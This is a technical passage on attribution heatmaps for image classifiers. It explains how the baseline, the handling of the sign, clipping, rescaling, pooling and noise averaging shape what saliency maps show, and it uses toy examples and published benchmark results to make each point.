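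A brighter photograph is a harder case than a change of encoding, because the same pixel value still represents black. Restoring the original map of the three-pixel image would require raising the baseline to a uniform grey of 0.5, and nothing in the network establishes that this is the right baseline.

The baseline can also change the sign of a pixel's attribution. If we compare the original image, (1, 0.8, 0.2), with a uniform grey of 0.8 instead of black, integrated gradients gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). The grey image has no edges, so its score is also zero. The rightmost pixel's attribution changes from −0.2 to +0.6, yet both maps are complete and correct. Compared with black, the pixel's slight brightness weakens the edge beside it and lowers the score. The same pixel is dark compared with grey, and its darkness creates the edge and raises the score.

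*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. That meaning is always relative to the baseline, so readers can't interpret the sign of a pixel's attribution if the heatmap doesn't state its baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to compute the attributions with several baselines.

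## How signed attributions become heatmaps

An attribution map for a colour photograph has three signed numbers per pixel, while the usual heatmap has one non-negative intensity. To make the heatmap, software combines the three numbers, removes or colour-codes the signs, clips extreme values, often blurs the result, rescales it, and lays it over the photograph. Each step discards information. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the way values are turned into colours can greatly change the impression a map gives.

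### From three colour values to one

Suppose a pixel's attributions are +3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue. Summing them gives 0, so the pixel disappears from the heatmap. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their gradient maps, gives 3, so the pixel looks important. Setting the negative values to zero and then averaging gives 1.

Only the sum preserves completeness. Averaging the signed values divides every pixel by three, which makes no difference once the map is rescaled. But the values can sum to zero even when the classifier used the pixel. Here the red value counts for the class and the other two count against it, so the pixel's hue matters, and a heatmap of sums cannot show that.

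### What to do with the sign

The three-pixel network has grey pixels, so its map of (2, −0.8, −0.2) needs no colour step. Its score is 1.

| Treatment of the sign | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | (2, −0.8, −0.2) | 1 |
| Take absolute values | (2, 0.8, 0.2) | 3 |
| Keep only positive values | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Keep only positive values for each hidden unit, then add the units | (2, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 |

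Only the signed map adds up to the score, which is the positive contributions minus the size of the negative ones, here 2 − 1 = 1. Taking absolute values adds the negative contributions instead of subtracting them, which gives 3, and a positive-only map drops them, which gives 2. The error grows with the amount of cancellation. For the brightened image from the previous section, whose map is (3, −1.3, −0.7), the absolute values add up to 5, although the score is still 1.

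Turning the middle pixel black doubles the score, but the absolute map shows it 40% as bright as the first pixel, so a reader would take it for evidence. The positive-only map is also misleading. It hides the middle pixel, even though the hidden unit h₂ supplies 0.6 of the score and is active only because that pixel is brighter than the one on its right. Separating the signs for each hidden unit before adding shows the pixel at 0.8 but hides the −1.6 it receives through h₁.

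Absolute values make most sense for gradients, when the reader wants to know where a small change would move the score in either direction. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient, because brightening it strengthens the contrast, and a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative one. Both balls are evidence for "ball", so the sign depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background, not on whether its pixels support the class. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They considered the sign worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white on black, because a positive gradient then has the same meaning in every image.

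A positive-only map suits readers who want to see the content that supports the class. It needs contributions instead of gradients, since a contribution's sign shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the score relative to the baseline. The negative attributions it hides may or may not be important. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds. Most lay right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge get opposite signs. Occasionally a whole feature was negative, meaning it counted against the predicted class. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the first kind redundant and the second worth showing. Because nobody can tell in advance which kind a map contains, they advise showing experts both signs at first and dropping the negative values only if they prove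 mostly redundant. The three-pixel example suggests more caution about treating the first kind as redundant, because a negative pixel can be part of the evidence for the class.

A signed map, with one colour for positive values and another for negative, is the right choice for a reader who wants to know what counted for and against the class. It is also the only version that a reader can check against the score. However, it looks cluttered, especially where the sign changes from one pixel to the next. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that dropping the sign can make maps from two very different networks look similar, which matters for tests that compare a trained network with a randomised one.

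### Clipping and blurring

A few pixels usually have much larger attributions than the rest. If the strongest pixel gets full brightness and the others get brightness in proportion, the map may be almost entirely black, as Smilkov and colleagues observed with gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured the effect with integrated gradients on a photograph of a fireboat. A proportional display showed roughly the 500 strongest pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution, counting positive and negative values alike. It highlighted the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the structure of the boat. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, a display would have to show about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total.

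The usual remedy is to clip the map, which means setting every value above some limit to that limit. In the fireboat map, the strongest pixel was 25 times as strong as the weakest pixel needed to cover 75% of the positive attribution. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the weaker pixel would have a value of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the weaker pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. But it also made the top 1% of pixels look equally strong, however much their attributions differed.

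Sundararajan and colleagues also made an attribution map for a classifier that had correctly diagnosed severe diabetic eye disease from a retinal photograph. The proportional display left out many of the small haemorrhages and swollen blood vessels that specialists look for. A version clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles showed them, and both ophthalmologists who compared the two preferred it. Their preference shows that the clipped picture was more useful to them, but it is weaker evidence about the classifier, because doctors naturally favour a picture that marks what they would have marked themselves.

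Blurring and similar filters make a map look less noisy. Sundararajan and colleagues used one standard operation to fill small holes and another to remove stray specks, which discards isolated pixels and exact positions. They acknowledge that a classifier might rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case the cleaner map would be less faithful, and they suggest letting the user adjust the clean-up separately.

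The heatmap also depends on whether the software blurs before or after removing the signs. Averaging the three signed values (2, −0.8, −0.2) gives 0.33 because they partly cancel, while averaging their absolute values gives 1. A region where strong positive and negative values alternate will therefore look faint if the software blurs first, and evenly bright if it takes absolute values first.

### Rescaling and overlaying

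Most software then divides each map by its own largest value, so that every heatmap uses the full range of colours. The absolute map (2, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (1, 0.4, 0.1). An image with a score of 0.01 and a map of (0.02, −0.008, −0.002) would produce the same picture, although its evidence is a hundred times weaker. A bright red patch therefore marks the pixels with the largest attributions in that image, even if the evidence was weak. Using one scale for all images, or printing the numbers beside the colours, would preserve the difference.

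Another common formula subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. If the map still has its signs, this moves zero. The three-pixel map becomes (1, 0, 0.21), and a pixel that contributed nothing would be at 0.29. The third pixel now has a positive intensity even though it lowers the score, and the heatmap doesn't show which intensity separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

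Rescaling can also affect comparisons between classes. For photographs with two recognisable objects, Smilkov and colleagues computed a map for each class, scaled both to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. The difference shows whether the two maps mark different places, as intended, but not which class had more evidence, because scaling gives a weak map the same range as a strong one.

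The last step is to combine the heatmap with the photograph. Overlaying the heatmap in colour may hide details the reader wants to check, and placing the two side by side makes it hard to match a bright patch to the right spot in the photograph. A third option is to use the heatmap as a mask, so the photograph shows through only where the attribution is high. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) did this for the fireboat class, using input times gradient as a soft mask.

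A mask makes the explanation look much more detailed than it is. If a blurry patch of attribution uncovers a dog's face, the detail in the eyes and fur comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that multiply the gradient by the image, because an edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Such methods also never highlight a black ball if black has the value zero.

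### A display recipe in practice

Melander and colleagues describe their display procedure in unusual detail. They want to show which parts of an image a group of channels uses when it contributes to a class. After multiplying the gradients by the pixel values, as in the simple formula from the previous section, they take these steps:

1. Separate positive from negative contributions for each hidden unit, discard the negative ones, and add up the rest over the selected channels and all positions.
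2. Average the three colour values.
3. Apply a median filter of size 4, which replaces each value with the median of a small block around it.
4. Rescale the map to between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply it by 7 and set everything above 1 to 1.
6. Multiply the photograph by the result, after standardising the photograph's mean and variance.

For the three-pixel network, the first step gives (2, 0.8, 0). The network is too small for the median filter, so rescaling comes next and gives (1, 0.4, 0). Multiplying by 7 gives (7, 2.8, 0), and clipping gives (1, 1, 0). The final mask shows the first two pixels at full strength and hides the third. A reader could not tell that the middle pixel's net contribution was negative, or that the first pixel's was much larger.

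The factor of 7 gives full brightness to every pixel with at least one seventh of the maximum, or about 14%, so the mask is close to a yes-or-no picture of where contributions are positive. The median filter removes a bright pixel if most of its neighbours are near zero. Standardising the photograph gives average colours a value near zero, so multiplying by the mask hardly changes those areas, whatever their attribution.

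The gradients in these pictures are of the softmax probability, not the logit, so a pixel can appear in the mask because it lowers the logit of a competing class. When the classifier is almost certain of a class, the probability barely changes with that class's logit. At 99.9%, a small increase in the logit raises the probability by only a thousandth as much. The contributions are then tiny, but rescaling displays them at full brightness.

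These choices suit the purpose reasonably well. In photographs from several classes, the masks for two groups of channels associated with violins revealed recurring features such as shiny wood and hands, a useful clue to what the channels respond to. But because each mask has its own scale, readers cannot tell from the pictures whether either group contributed as much to the other classes as to "violin". Melander and colleagues note that averaging the colours hides information in the maps, and they leave the negative contributions to future work.

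### When the sign changes the result

The treatment of the sign also affects experiments that never display a heatmap, because many tests rank the pixels by attribution and then remove them in that order. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, trained five networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with an accuracy of almost 100%. They ranked pixels by the signed gradient, by its absolute value, or by the gradient times the input, and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average value of the dataset. (They used the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the right class becomes more probable, and so they put negative gradients first.)

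| Pixels replaced | Random order | Absolute gradient | Signed gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 74.1% | 56.6% |
| Top 30% | 99.9% | 67.1% | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| Top 50% | 99.8% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% |

With absolute values, accuracy sank towards 54%, about what a classifier would achieve by guessing. With signs, it fell well below that, probably because using the signed rankings removes the pixels that support the right digit and leaves those that oppose it, so the remaining evidence favours the wrong digit. Using the absolute ranking removes both kinds. The signed rankings are better by the usual standard of these tests, but they measure a pixel's support for the right digit rather than its influence in either direction.

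With all ten digits, the advantage depended on how many pixels were replaced. Replacing the top 10% reduced accuracy to 58.5% for the signed gradient and 69.3% for the absolute one, but replacing the top 30% reduced it to 45.9% for the signed gradient and 36.8% for the absolute one.

When Subramanian and colleagues replaced pixels with the brightest value instead of the average, the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels switched. This is expected from the definition of the gradient, whose sign describes how the class score changes when a pixel gets brighter. Replacing a pixel with white brightens it, but replacing it with a darker value does the opposite, so a signed gradient does not identify "supporting" pixels until someone specifies the direction of the change.

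The same distinction can change how methods rank. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They restored pixels to a blurred image in ranked order, removed them from the sharp image in the same order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the class score, where a larger gap is better. They tested each method twice, ranking pixels once by absolute values and once by positive values only. The table shows four of the methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Blur-IG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. Reveal-IG, Murphy and Shrestha's own method, averages over random images that gradually close in on the real one.

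| Method | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive only | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

SmoothGrad does about twice as well as integrated gradients on both networks when pixels are ranked by absolute values, but only about a quarter as well when they are ranked by positive values. With the same change, Blur-IG falls from first to fifth among the eight methods on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad's drop fits the example of the dark and white balls, since it produces gradients, whose signs do not separate supporting from opposing content. Murphy and Shrestha also note that the methods' pictures look more alike in absolute values, so a reader who sees only those may miss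 the differences.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) tuned the choice between signed and absolute values. For several methods, they tried each layer of the network with and without absolute values on 50 validation images and kept the versions that did best. One of their own methods ended up with signed values at one layer of VGG16 and absolute values at a nearby layer. Their comparison of methods therefore mixes the two conventions, though they label them.

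Their ResNet18 results include both signed and absolute maps for Deconvolution, an older method. The selectivity test measures how fast the class score falls as the top-ranked pixels are altered, and a lower number means a faster fall. The signed map scored 3.93, a random map 4.07 and the absolute map 5.47. The attributions were therefore slightly better than chance with their signs and clearly worse without them. Another removal test showed hardly any difference between the two versions, so the result also depends on the test.

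### Sensitivity to other settings

Many attribution methods have their own settings, such as the number of samples or the size of a patch. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied these settings for 1,735 photographs that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels.

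Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad from 0 to 800. The map of the standard ResNet-50 became steadily more like the plain gradient map of the robust one, with a similarity up to 1.4 times as high on average. They warn that smoothing can make two very different classifiers seem alike. Part of the resemblance may be genuine, because SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, and robust training also tends to make a classifier smoother. However, the smoothed version is a different classifier from the one the user set out to explain.

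Methods that cover parts of the image have the same difficulty. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and slid a square patch across the image, recording how the classifier's output changed. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because they never hid enough of the ball to affect the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches produced a highlighted area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the object's size, which the user may not know.

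LIME, which covers random combinations of image regions, often gave a different map when only the random seed changed. In a test that restores the top-ranked pixels to an empty image, changing the number of regions caused 130 times as much variation as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that destroys the classification, the number of search steps caused 74 times as much variation as the seed, and the blur radius about 17 times as much.

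Similar-looking maps can also receive different scores. Changing the sliding patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps nearly identical, but for the standard networks the error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average. Across the settings Bansal and colleagues compared, a single image's localisation results varied by about half their average for the standard networks and about a third for the robust ones. Most studies report averages over a whole dataset, which don't show this variation.

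## Why neighbouring pixels receive opposite signs

In the signed attribution map of a photograph, positive and negative values often alternate from pixel to pixel, even inside an object that the classifier recognises correctly. This sign oscillation makes the map look like television static. A pixel's sign can also differ between a photograph and an almost identical copy, or between two networks with the same design and training data. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others, although researchers tend to call them all "noise".

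Signs can differ between neighbouring pixels without changing between images, and two tiny classifiers show that these effects are separate. The score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ has the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) for every image, so neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, but no pixel's sign ever changes. The score |x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2| has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) if the average brightness is above 0.5 and (−1, −1, −1, −1) if it is below, so neighbouring pixels always have the same sign, but a tiny change in the image can reverse the whole map.

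### Filters that compare neighbouring pixels

Many filters in the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and stripes by giving neighbouring pixels opposite weights. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so these pixels receive opposite signs.

Consider a score for fine stripes:

y = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + |x₄ − x₃|

A small ReLU network can compute this score, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For the striped image (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), each absolute difference between neighbouring pixels is 0.6, so the score is 1.8. The table shows the gradient and the contributions measured from three uniform baselines.

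| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution, black baseline | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Contribution, grey baseline (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Contribution, white baseline | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The score measures only stripes, so the whole texture supports the class. Yet with a black baseline, both dark pixels have negative contributions. These values are correct in a narrow sense, since turning x₃ black increases the contrast and raises the score by 0.4, matching its contribution of −0.4. But the dark pixels are not evidence against the class, because making them as bright as their neighbours would reduce the score to zero.

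Swapping the light and dark stripes leaves the score at 1.8 but reverses every sign in the gradient and in the black-baseline map, so the signs show where the bright stripes are rather than which pixels support the class.

With a grey baseline halfway between the stripes, all four contributions are positive, although the gradient still alternates. Part of the oscillation in a contribution map therefore comes from the baseline. A real photograph would need a different grey for every region. A blurred copy of the photograph approximates this, since blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings.

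Melander and colleagues found a similar mixture of signs inside ResNet-50. For each channel, they added up the positive and negative contributions separately across all positions. In early layers, the sizes of the two totals were strongly correlated, so a channel with a large positive total usually had a large negative one too. The correlation weakened in deeper layers, where each channel's contributions tended more towards a single sign.

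One possible explanation is that early channels need both signs because edges and textures are strongly correlated across an image, and opposing contributions can remove the redundancy. Cells in the retina do something similar when they subtract the brightness of the surroundings from that of the centre. However, a channel with large contributions overall may also simply have more of both signs.

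The finding concerns positions in hidden layers and does not show that opposite signs lie next to each other. It also doesn't mean that deep channels have smooth pixel maps, because the early filters split every contribution into positive and negative parts again when it passes back to the pixels, as in the three-pixel network.

### ReLUs that switch between similar images

A ReLU either passes the gradient back or blocks it. If a small change in the image moves a hidden unit's input across zero, the gradient gains or loses every path through that unit. In the stripe score, suppose x₁ is 0.50 and x₂ is 0.51. The gradient of the first term, |x₂ − x₁|, with respect to x₂ is +1. If x₂ drops to 0.49, the gradient becomes −1, although the term is still 0.01 and the change in the image is too small to see.

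A deep network has many of these switches. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied their combined effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to learn why very deep networks are hard to train. They began with untrained networks that take a single number as input and have 200 hidden units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with hardly any relation between its values at neighbouring inputs.

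Their explanation starts from the fact that the gradient is a sum over all routes from the input to the output. Each route adds the product of its weights, but only if every hidden unit along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units in common. Half of the units that are active for the first input are then also active for the second. Over L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2^L of their active routes. Because the weights are random, different routes are uncorrelated, and only the shared ones make the two gradients similar. The correlation between the gradients is therefore

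1/2^L

After ten layers, this is about 0.001.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. Without batch normalisation, the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L. With batch normalisation, and with each layer's own output multiplied by a factor β before the addition, it is approximately

1/(β√L)

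For 100 layers, the model behind this approximation predicts a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1, but only 0.1 when β is 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

These results compare the gradients for two nearby inputs, meaning two different images, so they don't show whether neighbouring pixels within one image have gradients of the same sign. The formulas also don't fit pairs of almost identical photographs, which activate far more than a quarter of the units in common. The analysis applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients to become less shattered as the network learns.

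Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at one pixel of a photograph while changing the image very slightly. The photograph looked the same and the trained network still classified it correctly, but the gradient's values for red, green and blue changed considerably, even compared with the largest gradient anywhere in the image. One pixel isn't enough to establish how common such fluctuations are, but the example shows that they can remain after training.

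### Gaps left by pooling and striding

Max-pooling sends the gradient back only to the largest unit in each block, so the other units receive none. For example, suppose a row of five pixels has the values (1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0), and four hidden units each subtract a pixel from its left neighbour, giving 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Pooling combines the first two units and the last two, and each pair receives a gradient of 1.

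| | Gradient at the four hidden units | Gradient at the five pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 1, −1) |
| Average pooling | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5) |

With average pooling, every interior pixel receives +0.5 from one unit and −0.5 from the next, so the values cancel. Max-pooling often sets the gradient of one of those units to zero, which leaves the other unit's value uncancelled. The pooling layer only creates the zeros, and the filters below it, which compare neighbouring pixels, turn them into alternating signs.

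Striding has a related effect. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time. If it is three pixels wide, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so neighbouring pixels receive gradient from different numbers of filter positions.

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced these patterns through two trained networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They measured how much of the gradient's variation had a high spatial frequency, meaning it occurred over a few pixels instead of gradually across the image. The high-frequency part rose sharply at each max-pooling step, where the gradients showed a checkerboard. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the checkerboard fade, but some fine variation remained, possibly because of striding. In VGG16, reducing the pooling stride from 2 to 1 also weakened the high frequencies, but increasing it to 4 made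 little difference.

An untrained ResNet50 had much the same frequency profile as the trained one. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the architecture, not the training, causes the pattern, and they call it an artefact. However, the zero gradients that max-pooling produces are correct, because a small change to a unit that is not the largest in its block leaves the score unchanged. If another unit overtakes the largest one, the gradient moves to that unit. Max-pooling therefore adds to the differences between the gradients of similar images as well as to those between neighbouring pixels.

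### Differences between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can therefore end up with different weights and different attribution maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The networks all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

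For each validation image, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the gradient at every pixel across the 30 networks. They then divided the overall size of the mean map by the overall size of the standard deviations. The average ratio was 0.59, so the differences between networks were about 70% larger than what the networks had in common. As a rough guide, if a pixel's gradient followed a bell curve across the networks with this ratio of mean to standard deviation, about 28% of the networks would give the pixel the opposite sign from the average.

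More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. On the same images and network design, the ratio was 0.65 for DeepLIFT, 0.70 for integrated gradients and only 0.39 for SHAP, which is based on the averaging over orders used in Shapley values. Grad-CAM reached 2.36, but it works on a late layer and produces a much coarser map. Even its maps sometimes differed enough to suggest different explanations, although Woerl and colleagues picked their examples for this variability.

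Starting all the networks from the same weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to only 0.83, so the random choices made during training matter as well as the random starting weights. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio rose with more filters per layer and fell with more layers. It fell most sharply when ReLUs or max-pooling were added. However, replacing the ReLU in VGG19 with a smooth activation function made little difference, so the ReLU's sharp corner is probably not the cause. Woerl and colleagues suggest that nonlinear networks either amplify small numerical differences or settle into different solutions.

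Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging 50 improves it by about 7. This helps a scientist who wants to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop, but it is much less useful for explaining why one classifier made a decision. Different networks may recognise a dog by different parts of its body, so each map may be accurate for its own network. Woerl and colleagues attribute some of the variation between maps to this.

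### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the best-known repair. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range usually worked best, and that the maps changed little further with more than 50 copies. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images and, by eye, judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses almost the same settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

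SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, not over neighbouring pixels, so the oscillation in the stripe score's gradient can survive. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10% of the range from black to white, the differences of 0.6 between the stripes almost never change sign, and the averaged gradient remains (−1, 2, −2, 1). If the stripes differ by only 0.02, the same noise reverses each difference in about 44% of the copies, and the averaged gradient shrinks to about (−0.11, 0.22, −0.22, 0.11).

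SmoothGrad therefore removes signs that depend on faint differences and keeps those that depend on strong ones. This helps if the faint differences are irrelevant, but not if the classifier relies on a faint texture, as a detector of AI-generated images may.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the noise level as a compromise between locality and stability. Adding more noise makes the map fluctuate less, but the map then describes the classifier over a wider neighbourhood of the actual image. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this compromise in terms of frequencies. Here, a high frequency means that the score rises and falls rapidly as a pixel's brightness changes, regardless of the neighbouring pixels' values.

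A rapid wave has steep slopes even if it is small, so taking the gradient exaggerates high frequencies. Adding noise suppresses them, because the average includes both rising and falling slopes. If the method squares the gradients before averaging them, the two effects together give each frequency ω the weight

ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

This weight is largest at ω ≈ 0.11/σ. With σ = 0.1, the map mainly reflects waves that complete about one cycle between black and white. Doubling the noise level σ halves that frequency. The noise level therefore determines which part of the classifier's behaviour the map shows. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that maps made with different noise levels can contradict each other.

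They also prove that the sign of the averaged gradient in integrated gradients can depend on how far the path extends from the image. For example, a score may rise overall as a pixel gets brighter but dip slightly near the pixel's actual value. The average slope is then negative over a short path and positive over a long one. A negative sign is therefore not necessarily evidence against the class, even if no neighbouring pixel is involved. They recommend squared gradients partly because signed values can cancel when averaged, but squaring also removes the direction of the effect.

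SmoothGrad does little to reduce differences between training runs, because averaging over noisy copies of an image smooths the behaviour of one network without making it more like another. When Woerl and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, the ratio for ResNet18 was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for integrated gradients alone, though they tested the combination on only 50 images.

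### Filtering out fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues directly remove the oscillation across pixels. Their method, FORGrad, splits the gradient into spatial frequencies and deletes those above a cut-off before computing the attribution map. They chose the cut-off separately for each combination of network and attribution method, to maximise a faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The score compares how the class probability changes as pixels are added or removed in ranked order. They then tested the filter on a separate set of 1,280 photographs.

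The table shows the faithfulness scores before and after filtering. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

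Filtering produced large gains on ResNet50. Filtered SmoothGrad scored close to the 0.41 of RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, and took 48 seconds per 100 images, compared with 626 for RISE. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the transformer's generally smaller gains to its lack of max-pooling and its smoother gradients. Filtering still raised SmoothGrad's score on the transformer from 0.11 to 0.17, so max-pooling can't be the only reason filtering helps.

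The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same measure that they report. Tuning on separate images protects against a cut-off that suits particular photographs, but not against one that suits the quirks of the measure. A second measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad.

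Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the second measure. When they tested it on random maps unrelated to the network, scattered dots scored 0.31 and smooth blobs scored 0.14. The plain gradient scored 0.39 in the same test, so the measure seems to favour fine detail in itself. The faithfulness score did not favour the dots over the blobs.

Much of SmoothGrad's apparent gain depended on what replaced the removed pixels. The main test replaced them with zeros. With random noise instead, the plain gradient still improved from 0.17 to 0.28, but SmoothGrad improved only from 0.18 to 0.21 and integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.07.

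Discarding the sign can help almost as much as filtering. SquareGrad, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, scored 0.36 on ResNet50 without a filter, slightly below filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering did not improve SquareGrad's score further.

The order of filtering and multiplication also matters. For the stripe image, the simplest filter replaces each pair of pixels with its average:

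| Order | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | (−0.2, 1.6, −0.4, 0.8) | 1.8 |
| Multiply by the pixel values, then filter | (0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| Filter the gradient, then multiply | (0.1, 0.4, −0.1, −0.4) | 0 |

Filtering last makes the whole texture positive and keeps the total equal to the classifier's score. Filtering first removes the evidence, because the alternating gradient is the classifier's response to the stripes. But on ResNet50, filtering first gave better faithfulness scores, with 0.26 instead of 0.22 for input times gradient and 0.31 instead of 0.26 for integrated gradients. The toy example is an extreme case, since natural photographs are not made up entirely of one-pixel stripes. Still, a map can do better on a faithfulness test while losing completeness.

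*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) criticises FORGrad for using the same cut-off for every image and only being able to suppress fine detail. A photograph of a zebra or a woven fabric may need more fine detail than one of a plain cup. Its proposed method sets the boundary between coarse and fine detail separately for each image and can emphasise either.

Another option is to change the path of integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from the baseline and adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail. The usual straight path adds both together, so the classifier's response to fine detail affects the gradients from the start. The new path produced visibly cleaner maps and, unlike a filter, preserves completeness, as every path from the baseline to the image does. But the method is still based on the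 assumption that fine detail often contains noise, and cleaner maps do not prove that this is true of the classifier.

### Noise or a property of the classifier

Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to a network's decisions, but thought it more likely that the gradient fluctuates in essentially meaningless ways. Muzellec and colleagues went further, concluding that the gradient's high frequencies carry no useful information. They used the gradient to predict how small changes to the image would affect the network's output, and the predictions were almost as accurate after they filtered out the high frequencies. Predictions were much less accurate when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or shuffled values.

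To detect whether fine detail in the gradient matters, this test must change the image in equally fine detail. Brightening all four pixels of the stripe image by 0.1 leaves the score at 1.8, and a filtered gradient predicts that correctly. Making the light stripes 0.1 lighter and the dark ones 0.1 darker raises the score by 0.6. The unfiltered gradient predicts this increase exactly, while the gradient averaged over pairs predicts no change.

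An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier gives a different answer. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to get that different answer. If the gradient's fine pattern were just a calculation error, changing the pixels to follow it would have no particular effect.

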